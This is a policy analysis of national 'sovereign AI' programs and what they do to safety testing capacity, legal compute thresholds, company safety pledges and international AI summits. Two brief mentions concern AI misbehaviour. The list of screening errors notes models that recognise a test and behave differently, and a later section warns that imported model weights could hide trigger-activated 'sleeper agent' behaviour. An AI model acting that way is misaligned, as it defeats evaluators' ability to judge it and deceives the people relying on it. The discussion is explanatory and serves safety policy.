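The US tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about an eighth of AISI's budget. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Other countries can't learn from its tests if the results aren't published.

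IFP put the center's 2026 funding at $15 million, which includes part of a government loan. It estimated that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

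Britain coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

In one joint exercise, members of the network tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise. Testers from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, as did researchers from Australia's national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

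A later exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

These exercises mainly improve methods. After members met in Seoul in July 2026, they issued the network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests of language models. A common method makes one institute's results more useful to another, but it doesn't determine which models each institute tests. If two institutes can each test 15 models and both choose the 15 most famous, together they cover 15 instead of 30, although the overlap has some value as a check on errors.

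### What more models do to coverage

If testers have K weeks of expert labor a year, developers release M models, and each model needs h weeks, evaluation coverage is

C = K / (M·h), up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose testers have 600 weeks of staff time a year and each model takes 20 weeks, so they can test 30 models a year. If developers release 40 models that year, coverage is 75 percent. If national programs add another 50, coverage falls to 33 percent, even though testers still test 30 models.

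At 46 working weeks a year, 600 weeks of work would take 13 people. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost about $4.6 million, less than Taiwan spent on TAIDE, so the cost of running tests is a weak excuse for low coverage. Developing the tests costs more. IFP's plan for the US center includes $24.6 million for staff to develop tests and standards, and $13.7 million for staff to run the tests and monitor the field.

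AISI has tested more than 30 systems in two years, which suggests a more realistic rate of roughly 15 a year. If each of the 63 or so national model projects released one model a year and AISI tested nothing else, it would test about a quarter of them. This comparison is unfair to AISI, which studies some systems in great depth and spends much of its time on other research.

The yearly average also doesn't account for deadlines. If a developer gives testers two weeks before release, an evaluation that takes 20 person-weeks needs ten people. A team of 13 could handle only one such model at a time, so if three developers released models in the same fortnight, two would go out without a full test. National models with public weights don't create this bottleneck, because testers can evaluate them whenever they have time.

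Adapted models take less work to test than the count suggests, because fine-tuning on ordinary local data is unlikely to add dangerous capabilities. Testers could examine a base model's dangerous capabilities once, then check what each developer changed and retest each adaptation's safeguards. If a full evaluation takes 20 weeks and a safeguard check takes three, ten adaptations of a base model that has already been tested would take 30 weeks instead of 200.

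A simple count also treats a weak model and a frontier model as equally important. Risk-weighted coverage corrects this:

C = (risk from the tested models) / (risk from all models).

Suppose testers can evaluate 30 models, and national programs add 50 weak models to the 40 that already exist. The share of models tested falls from 75 percent to 33 percent. But if each original model carries one unit of risk and each weak national model carries 0.02, the total risk is 41 units. Testing 30 of the original models then covers 73 percent of the risk, down only slightly from 75 percent before the national programs.

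This result depends on testers ignoring the weak models, and politics could make that difficult. A government that has paid for a national model may want its institute to test that model first, out of caution or to show it off. If ten of the 30 evaluations went to weak national models, testers would cover only 49 percent of the risk, so the national programs would have diluted testing even if none of their models were dangerous.

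### Finding the dangerous models first

The US government already triages by concentrating on the riskiest models. An executive order signed in June 2026 set up a classified test of hacking ability. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to selected partners. Participation is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

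The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, and proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors.

Triage is difficult because testers have to know which models are weak before they have tested them. They could screen every model quickly and fully evaluate only the suspicious ones. If a screen takes two weeks, screening all 90 models in the example uses 180 of the 600 weeks and leaves time for 21 full evaluations. If at most 21 models are dangerous and the screen finds them all, testers can fully evaluate every dangerous model.

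A screen will miss some, though. If 20 models are dangerous and it recognizes 90 percent of them, two go out with a clean result, which may be worse than no result because users will trust it. Several kinds of error make a strong model look weak:

- The model refuses to answer, and the tester mistakes this for ignorance.
- The tester gives the model too little computing power or poor tools.
- The model recognizes the test and behaves differently, a problem that Chan described to Axios.
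- The test is in the wrong language or leaves out the model's specialty, such as a country's defense data.

Screening models with a general benchmark takes the fewest resources. In 2026, it would have been enough to separate most national models from Kimi K3 and to pick out South Korea's Motif 3 for a closer look. But AISI warned that its hacking results are weak evidence about other dangers, and general benchmarks have a similar limit. A small model trained on biological data could score badly on general questions and still deserve a full evaluation.

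Adding models makes errors more likely even when nearly all the added models are harmless. If five of the 50 supposedly weak models were as risky as the leading ones, the total risk would be 45.9 units, and evaluators who tested only 30 well-known models would cover 65 percent of that risk.

### Which models the law covers

Several laws screen models by a compute threshold because a developer knows how much computation it used before anyone tests the model. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

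| Law | Training operations | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None | Evaluate the model, then assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Some duties apply only above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
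| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, set by decree | None | Assess and manage risks |

A model above the EU's figure is presumed to carry systemic risk, and the authorities can also designate models below it. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules in 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU and South Korea define general-purpose AI by a capability trigger or official designation. Most of the others rely on a written description of the technology.

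By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses 70 billion parameters per token would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^25-operation threshold. Most national models trained from scratch are smaller, so they would need even more data.

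| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2.6 to 3.9 × 10^24 | 26–39% | 3–4% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-4 (United States, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 21% |

The estimate for Apertus assumes 15 trillion tokens, the amount its developers used for the first version. Schwab and colleagues also place Mistral and Cohere below 10^26, though either could exceed the EU's lower threshold.

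Exempting models like A.X K1 and Apertus is reasonable if they are weak, and it saves small developers from duties they can't afford. But computation is becoming a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Kimi K2.5 is more capable than GPT-4 but falls below all four thresholds. A national developer that used computation as efficiently as Moonshot could build a similarly capable model that would also be exempt unless the authorities designated it.

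South Korea's $3.5 billion program will probably be large enough to cross the thresholds. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per processor, the rate assumed in the estimate for A.X K1, its 10,000 processors would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 289. The program is buying newer processors, which should be faster. The government's own flagship project could then be subject to the strictest part of South Korea's AI law.

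Lawmakers used revenue thresholds to spare startups, but the thresholds may unintentionally benefit state-backed developers too. A publicly funded university consortium could cross the compute threshold and still avoid the duties reserved for large companies, because it sells almost nothing. SK Telecom, a large telecoms company, earns far more than $500 million a year, but its models have used too little computation to come under the American laws.

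Outside evaluators may never test a national model, even if its developer is above the threshold and its country has both an AI law and a testing institute. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's law requires developers to assess risks, but they can do this themselves. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study has the power to act on its findings.

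### When a national program also pays for testers

Coverage falls only if the number of models grows faster than the number of testers, and national programs can pay for both. In the example with 90 models, coverage is one-third. Keeping it there takes about seven more weeks of testing for each additional model, or roughly $50,000 at IFP's labor cost. A government that spends millions on a model could easily afford this if it can use existing tests.

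Free tools make it cheaper to start a testing institute. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI also made cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026.

A new institute can do work that AISI would struggle to do from London. Its native speakers are the most likely to notice when a model's safeguards fail in the local language, including the foreign models that most of the country's citizens use. A Thai institute that tested ChatGPT and Gemini in Thai would add to safety even if it never tested a Thai model.

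A state with its own testers can also judge foreign models without relying on the countries that built them. This argument grew stronger in 2026, when the US center stopped publishing and the White House interrupted Britain's access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some critical infrastructure will need "sovereign assurance", meaning checks by domestic firms that meet a high standard. They want AISI to help set the requirements and Britain's accreditation service to certify the firms.

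It is less clear whether a country needs its own model to build such expertise. Training a model teaches people how models fail, and the computers used for training can also run evaluations. But Britain's government created AISI after its advisers rejected a "BritGPT", and AISI became the leading public tester by studying other countries' models. In a small country, a model project may hire the few people who could have staffed a testing institute.

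Britain is now expanding both AISI, which tests AI models, and its newer Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the fund (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Other countries have also combined the two. South Korea's testers took part in the February 2025 exercise on languages, four months before the government launched its contest for national models. Singapore co-led both joint exercises while developing SEA-LION and funding a safety benchmark in the region's languages. Japan, one of the two largest spenders in the CNAS index, also co-led both. China is adding capacity too. A research center under its industry ministry is building a benchmark that covers 31 safety risks, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target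 large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

These examples don't show that model programs caused governments to pay for testing. Richer countries with technical universities are more likely to have both, and in Britain and South Korea the testers were working before the main national program began.

Many countries have a sovereign AI program but no comparable tester. Seven of the network's non-EU members could appear in the CNAS index, which excludes the United States. Even if the EU's AI Office counts as a tester for all 27 member states, the network covers at most 34 of the index's 67 countries. The other 33 or more have at least one sovereign AI project but no seat in the network, though some, like India, have their own safety institute, and many of the projects are data centers that produce no model to test.

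The United Arab Emirates, the index's other top spender, is outside the network and has produced several models. Schwab and colleagues found that the country's provisions on evaluation apply only to particular sectors. Switzerland is also outside the network, and they found no provisions there on evaluating general-purpose AI. Even so, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 had better outside testing than most national models, largely because of the defense department's specialists. A country that already has such experts may not need a dedicated institute, but the next developer could choose not to ask them to test its model.

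## What national programs do to international safety norms

Few laws oblige a developer to let outsiders test its models, so AI safety depends heavily on norms, meaning companies' public promises and the non-binding principles that governments agree on. National programs could weaken these norms by increasing the number of developers that have to agree to them. Governments might also shield companies they fund from strict rules, or spend international summits discussing independence from foreign AI and neglect the dangers of AI.

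### The promises companies made in Seoul

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before releasing them;
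- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't;
- publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. They cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer far behind the frontier could sign and argue that none of its models counted. Companies that sign are also supposed to set their thresholds for intolerable risk with input from their home governments "as appropriate". A developer in a new country can therefore bring in another government with its own view of what is intolerable.

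Five of the first 16 signatories are national champions or state-backed developers from outside the United States and China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Signatory | Country | Published a framework | Score |
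|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | 24% |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No | |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | 10% |
| Mistral | France | No | |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | 8% |

The scores measure only what a company has written down. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last. Its framework explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models acting autonomously, on the grounds that research on these risks is immature.

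Mistral promised a framework but, according to the Future of Life Institute, had still not published one in June 2026. Mistral told Axios that the institute's grading penalizes open-source developers, that Mistral's customers decide how to deploy its models and can add their own controls, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). These objections reflect a real disagreement about who should be responsible for safety, but they don't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had promised.

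Sources differ on how many companies broke the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list, names six and treats IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM summarized its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. By the first, stricter count, nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with none of the three Chinese signatories and three of the six from other countries.

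Developers outside the United States have a worse record, but the numbers are small and money explains little of the difference. Magic, an American startup, published a framework, while IBM did not. Mistral also skipped the G7's voluntary reporting scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, but so did Meta and xAI.

Most developers in national programs, including SK Telecom, LG, Upstage, AI Singapore and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, are not among the twenty signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In January 2026, South Korea dropped Naver from its national contest, and companies that did not sign lead the three remaining teams. The decision moved public money away from a company with a published safety framework, though for unrelated reasons. The government could have required entrants to have such a framework.

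### Why competitors matter to a safety pledge

An agreement to keep an expensive safeguard resembles a cartel, in which companies agree to limit competition but each gains by cheating. In the standard economic model of a cartel, the number of members affects whether the agreement holds.

Suppose n equally good developers share a total profit of π a year while all of them keep the safeguard. If one drops it, that developer can offer a cheaper or less restrictive model and win every customer for a year. Then the others drop it too, and competition removes everyone's profit. Let δ be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today. Keeping the safeguard is worth π/n every year from now on, or (π/n)/(1 − δ) in total, and dropping it is worth π once. Each developer keeps the safeguard if

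δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two developers, a dollar next year has to be worth at least 50 cents today. With five it has to be worth 80 cents, and with ten, 90 cents. A startup that might run out of money within a year, or expects a rival to overtake it, won't value the future that highly.

The result depends on the developers being equally capable, so a weak newcomer changes little, as in the race to build the first very powerful AI. If the makers of Apertus dropped every safeguard, they would not win Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic would have no reason to respond.

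The leading companies' behavior fits this. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made the pledges depend on what competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but both would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

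A national program that reached the frontier would add another company to that list, and its government would also have to agree. So far, though, the companies that have weakened their pledges are American, and they were competing mainly with one another and with China.

### The fight over foundation models in Europe

In November 2023, the European Union was close to agreeing on its AI Act when France, Germany and Italy objected to the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They proposed no sanctions at first for breaking a code (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023).

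Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules, and the French and German governments were backing the two companies' financing in the same year. This is the clearest case of governments trying to shield national champions from safety rules, though that motive does not fully explain why Italy, which had no developer of similar prominence, joined them. On November 28, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn that leaving foundation models out of the law would make it a historic failure.

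The three governments lost the main argument, and the final law puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, with the strictest for models that carry systemic risk. Those duties took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from August 2026 the European Commission could enforce them by demanding information, requesting access to a model or recalling it.

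Some features of the law do suit a company like Mistral. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the transparency duties unless the model carries systemic risk (Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Codes also survived, but as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the law, and developers that don't sign still have to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, so most national developers would be outside it even if no one shielded them.

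| Company | Position on the Code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Declined |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No public position |

Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, but it signed the whole Code, while the much richer Meta refused. Signing is weak evidence of good intentions, because the law applies whether or not a company signs, and the Code is a convenient way to comply. The safety chapter requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework for any model with systemic risk, so Mistral may have written one that the public can't see.

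The EU later postponed part of the AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the delay to rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, as the amendment's most significant change. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The duties on general-purpose models had already been in effect for a year. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also bans some further uses of AI and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

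Mistral AI asked for "fast-track mechanisms" for compliance in a policy paper, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to simplify EU regulation while promoting the company in Paris. But the amendment's delay helps every company that sells high-risk systems in Europe, including American ones, so it was poorly suited to protecting Mistral from rules on frontier models, if that was the aim.

### Rules in twenty middle powers

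If shielding were common, countries with ambitious national programs should have weaker rules than other countries. Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty jurisdictions provides a rough check. It covers provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven have them in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to concern how people use AI as what a system can do. A government can usually enforce rules on use only after someone has misused a model.

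Weak rules are therefore normal among middle powers, whether or not they have a national champion. Two of the jurisdictions that regulate capable models directly, the EU and South Korea, also have some of the most prominent national developers. South Korea passed its AI law while planning to spend heavily on its own models. Kenya and Nigeria, which have no developer like Mistral to protect, are drafting some of the most demanding developer duties in the sample. A country without such a developer can more easily be strict, though drafts often change before they become law.

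Twenty jurisdictions are too few to separate the effect of having a national champion from those of wealth, legal tradition and closeness to the United States. Schwab and colleagues also chose the sample partly based on which languages their team could read, and left out defense, where governments may be most lenient with their own developers.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The first global AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about safety. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

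Six months later, the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda (CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*). China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Even so, the summit did more for safety than any other in the series. Besides the company commitments, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks (Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024)), and governments supported a larger network of safety institutes. The summit also featured a draft of the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

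The international AI summits shifted away from safety in Paris in February 2025. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the French hosts devoted substantial resources to showing off Mistral and attracting investors, whereas the two earlier summits had focused on safety and global governance. The final statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and did not set the thresholds that governments had discussed in Seoul. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

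France's wish to promote Mistral as a national champion clearly influenced the Paris summit's agenda. But the American delegation would have resisted a safety summit even if Mistral had never existed, and France could not have prevented that resistance.

By the Delhi summit in February 2026, AI sovereignty was a subject in its own right. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, an essay by an attendee, describes panel after panel on it. Speakers disagreed about what it means and who can afford it, but the attendee never heard anyone say it wasn't a worthwhile goal.

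The American government was also promoting sovereignty as an American export, although many governments want it in order to depend less on the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, offered other countries American-made infrastructure that they could run under their own authority, and a National Champions Initiative to help them develop their own companies. "They build it; it's yours," Kratsios said. In the same pitch, he rejected centralized global governance of AI.

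France repeated its approach when it hosted the G7 in June 2026, inviting Mistral's executives along with those of the leading American companies. Ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting scheme in May, but the leaders' June texts did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### Why catastrophic risk is missing from the debate

Debates over sovereignty rarely center on catastrophic threats, according to a workshop Stanford held with the Carnegie Endowment on June 17, 2026. In its memo, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests this is because many middle powers and emerging economies see large-scale cyberattacks, engineered diseases and rogue AI agents as remote, or as less urgent than their economic and political concerns. They worry more about depending on foreign companies and about AI replacing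 the informal workers many poorer economies rely on.

The memo summarizes expert discussion and ongoing research, so it can't show how common these views are or whether sovereign AI programs produced them. If a government worried little about catastrophic risk before it had a national program, the program did not cause that lack of concern. Participants thought priorities could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure.

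They also discussed a bargain in which the United States would guarantee a country access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. This requires trust, which was scarce five days after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. It also works best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

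National programs could make it harder for Washington to trade guaranteed access to AI models for safety commitments. A country with a decent model of its own needs that access less, so it would agree to fewer commitments in return. But it might also sign more willingly, because it would have a fallback if Washington broke the deal.

### What a national industry brings to the table

The Seoul summit supports the argument that a state with its own developers has more influence in negotiations. South Korea co-hosted it, and Naver, Samsung and two Emirati developers signed the commitments. Without such companies, South Korea and the UAE could have endorsed a declaration but would have had no developers of their own to sign the commitments.

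Britain started the series of international AI summits without a national frontier model, and Kenya has a seat in the international network of AI testers. France had Mistral and used its turn as summit host to promote the company. An AI industry can get a government a larger role, but the government still decides whether to use that role for safety.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers have almost no influence over frontier development now, and that safety advocates waste their credibility by pretending otherwise. He criticizes these advocates for hesitating to support European frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the race. He thinks middle powers might regain some influence over how others develop AI, but only after becoming strong by pursuing their own interests. He may be right about influence, but it is unclear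 whether a country that had worked so hard to catch up would then ask everyone to slow down.

A large market can also influence foreign developers through its laws, even without a strong industry. When companies find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to maintain separate products, those rules in effect apply worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe arguments for and against this "Brussels Effect" working for AI. Skeptics say a company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documentation for European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that customizing a model for each market would be expensive.

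Leicht expects the US government to intervene if European rules become a serious burden on American companies. There are signs that the rules have had a modest effect so far. The Future of Life Institute reports that as American and European compliance deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. California's law also requires frameworks, so European rules can't account for all of this change.

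Europe's power here comes from its customers and would exist without Mistral. A sovereign AI program could reduce that power. If European public offices bought only European models, American companies would have less business to lose by ignoring European rules.

### How much of the change sovereign AI caused

The timing suggests that sovereign AI programs did not cause most of the decline in safety norms. When the Seoul summit broadened the agenda in May 2024, there were only about 50 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Most of the growth in these projects came after the Paris summit, so it can't explain why that summit turned away from safety, though it could explain part of what happened in Delhi.

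American policy is a more likely cause of weaker cooperation than national AI programs are. In its final weeks, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped the number of advanced American chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration later abandoned the rule, but Frazier argues that other governments learned from it, and from the "America first" approach that followed, not to rely on the United States. The US government then declined to sign the Paris statement, rejected global governance in Delhi and cut off foreign users in June 2026. Each step gave other governments another reason to build their own AI, so weaker cooperation caused some of the growth in national programs, rather than the reverse.

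Frazier also thinks the causation runs in the other direction. As more governments treat AI as a strategic asset, they cooperate less, which creates the hostile world they were preparing for. Sovereignty explains a great deal if it is defined broadly enough to include what the United States is doing, as Frazier defines it. If the term covers only programs that aim to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, the evidence supports a smaller effect: a failed attempt to weaken one European law, a summit in Paris that also promoted Mistral, and less time for safety in Delhi. American companies did more direct damage by retreating from their pledges, and no middle power's national program caused them to retreat.

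Britain is trying to pursue sovereignty and safety together. On November 30, 2026, weeks after the government announced more money for its Sovereign AI Fund, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain will be asking other countries to accept norms it hasn't yet made binding at home. It will also need the support of the United States, a G20 member whose officials rejected centralized global governance nine months before Burnham's call.

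## How program design changes the number and quality of developers

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI has four main ways to spend its money. It can negotiate guaranteed access to the best foreign models, run open-weight models in its own data centers, back a national laboratory, or share one developer with other countries. Only the last two require a new developer.

| Question | Guaranteed access | National computing | One laboratory per country | One shared developer |
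|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many new developers? | None | None, apart from teams that adapt models | One per country | One |
| How capable are the models? | As good as the supplier will export | About three months behind the best closed models | Near the best open-weight models, if the laboratories succeed | At the frontier, if members pay enough |
| Who pays for safety? | The supplier | The original developer, then whoever adapts and runs the model | Each country | The members together |
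| Who can inspect? | Testers whom the supplier and its government admit | Anyone who downloads the weights | The home government, and everyone if the weights are public | The members, and outsiders if the members agree |
| What if foreign access ends? | The service stops | Downloaded models still run but become outdated | The models still run, but new chips may not arrive | The models still run, but new chips may not arrive |

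### Access in exchange for safety commitments

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that ordinary subscriptions are too fragile for something a whole economy relies on. He wants governments to sign national agreements with several foreign developers, covering public services and private companies. A supplier could raise its prices, ration computing power during shortages, or cut a country off. Being able to switch suppliers protects against high prices, and using data centers in several countries makes rationing less painful. No contract can rule out a complete cutoff, so Leicht also suggests secure local data centers for national security work and a weaker developer, such as Mistral, that European allies keep as a shared fallback. Even countries that import their AI might therefore help pay for a developer.

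An access agreement could also include safety rules. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding obligations on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, but only for systems above a threshold of computation and capability. Under the same agreement, countries would get help adapting open models and pooling computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

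Such a bargain would give countries a reason to adopt safety rules without adding another developer to test. Existing deals are less encouraging. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an AI partnership. Those terms may serve American security but don't make any model safer.

The supplier's government also has to keep its word. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how companies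 qualify. Woodward and Rogoyski think American developers' growing foreign revenue gives them a reason to keep serving other countries, but the June order showed that the US government can overrule the developers.

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach, arguing in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories would deepen its dependence on them. This risk is serious for a manufacturer that designs its products around one model, but smaller for one that can switch models.

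Buying access to a model doesn't bring a right to inspect it. Developers often keep their most capable models unreleased, and Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand visibility at their Montreal summit. Even Britain's testers temporarily lost access to new American models in 2026. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the return of that access a big win for the country.

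### Foreign models on national computers

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can build computers to run models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million more. They estimate that independent testing and a trained workforce would cost tens of millions a year, so by their figures a country could easily spend more on judging models than on adapting one.

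Open-weight models are already good enough for much of the work. ORF Middle East, a research organization, considers Chinese ones sufficient for most business tasks, and they cost a fraction of what American companies charge for closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights and keep enough computers to run the models, because another government could block the website that distributes them. But a stored model doesn't improve, and attackers may get newer ones.

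A government that hosts a model can filter requests and watch for misuse, but it has to trust what is in the weights. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that Chinese models could contain "sleeper agents", harmful behaviors that appear only after a particular trigger. Anyone can inspect public weights, but researchers have no reliable way to find every hidden behavior.

### One laboratory per country

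*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes that each country combine its scarce talent and computing power in one state-backed laboratory, with money from domestic companies that want an alternative to American AI. Informal agreements would link the laboratories, which might merge later. The essay recommends starting nationally because governments would struggle to agree on how to share costs and benefits.

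Japan's Noetra is close to this design. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that 44 companies and organizations have invested in it and that it is developing models for robots and other machines. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so a cutoff of American chips would still hurt it.

The number of developers would depend on how many governments joined the network. If ten did, there would be ten laboratories, each with its own training runs and safety team. Brookings suggests that countries could reduce this duplication by sharing major training runs, research and testing, while companies and governments built their own applications on the results.

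The larger safety problem comes from the laboratories' purpose. The essay proposes that they "extend the open-source frontier", which means publishing models better than any that attackers can already download. Most national models today are too weak to spread dangerous capabilities. If the plan worked, the laboratories' models would be strong enough, and even one successful laboratory could give everyone new capabilities.

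Leicht raised the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He expected the United States to object that a strong open follower would give terrorists and rogue states whatever the leading companies had built. Those companies would also have only about four months to sell a new model before a free one undercut it.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

Days after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that it would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier together. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they depend on the United States for security.

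| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones | $25 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and the power grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to write code | $3 billion |

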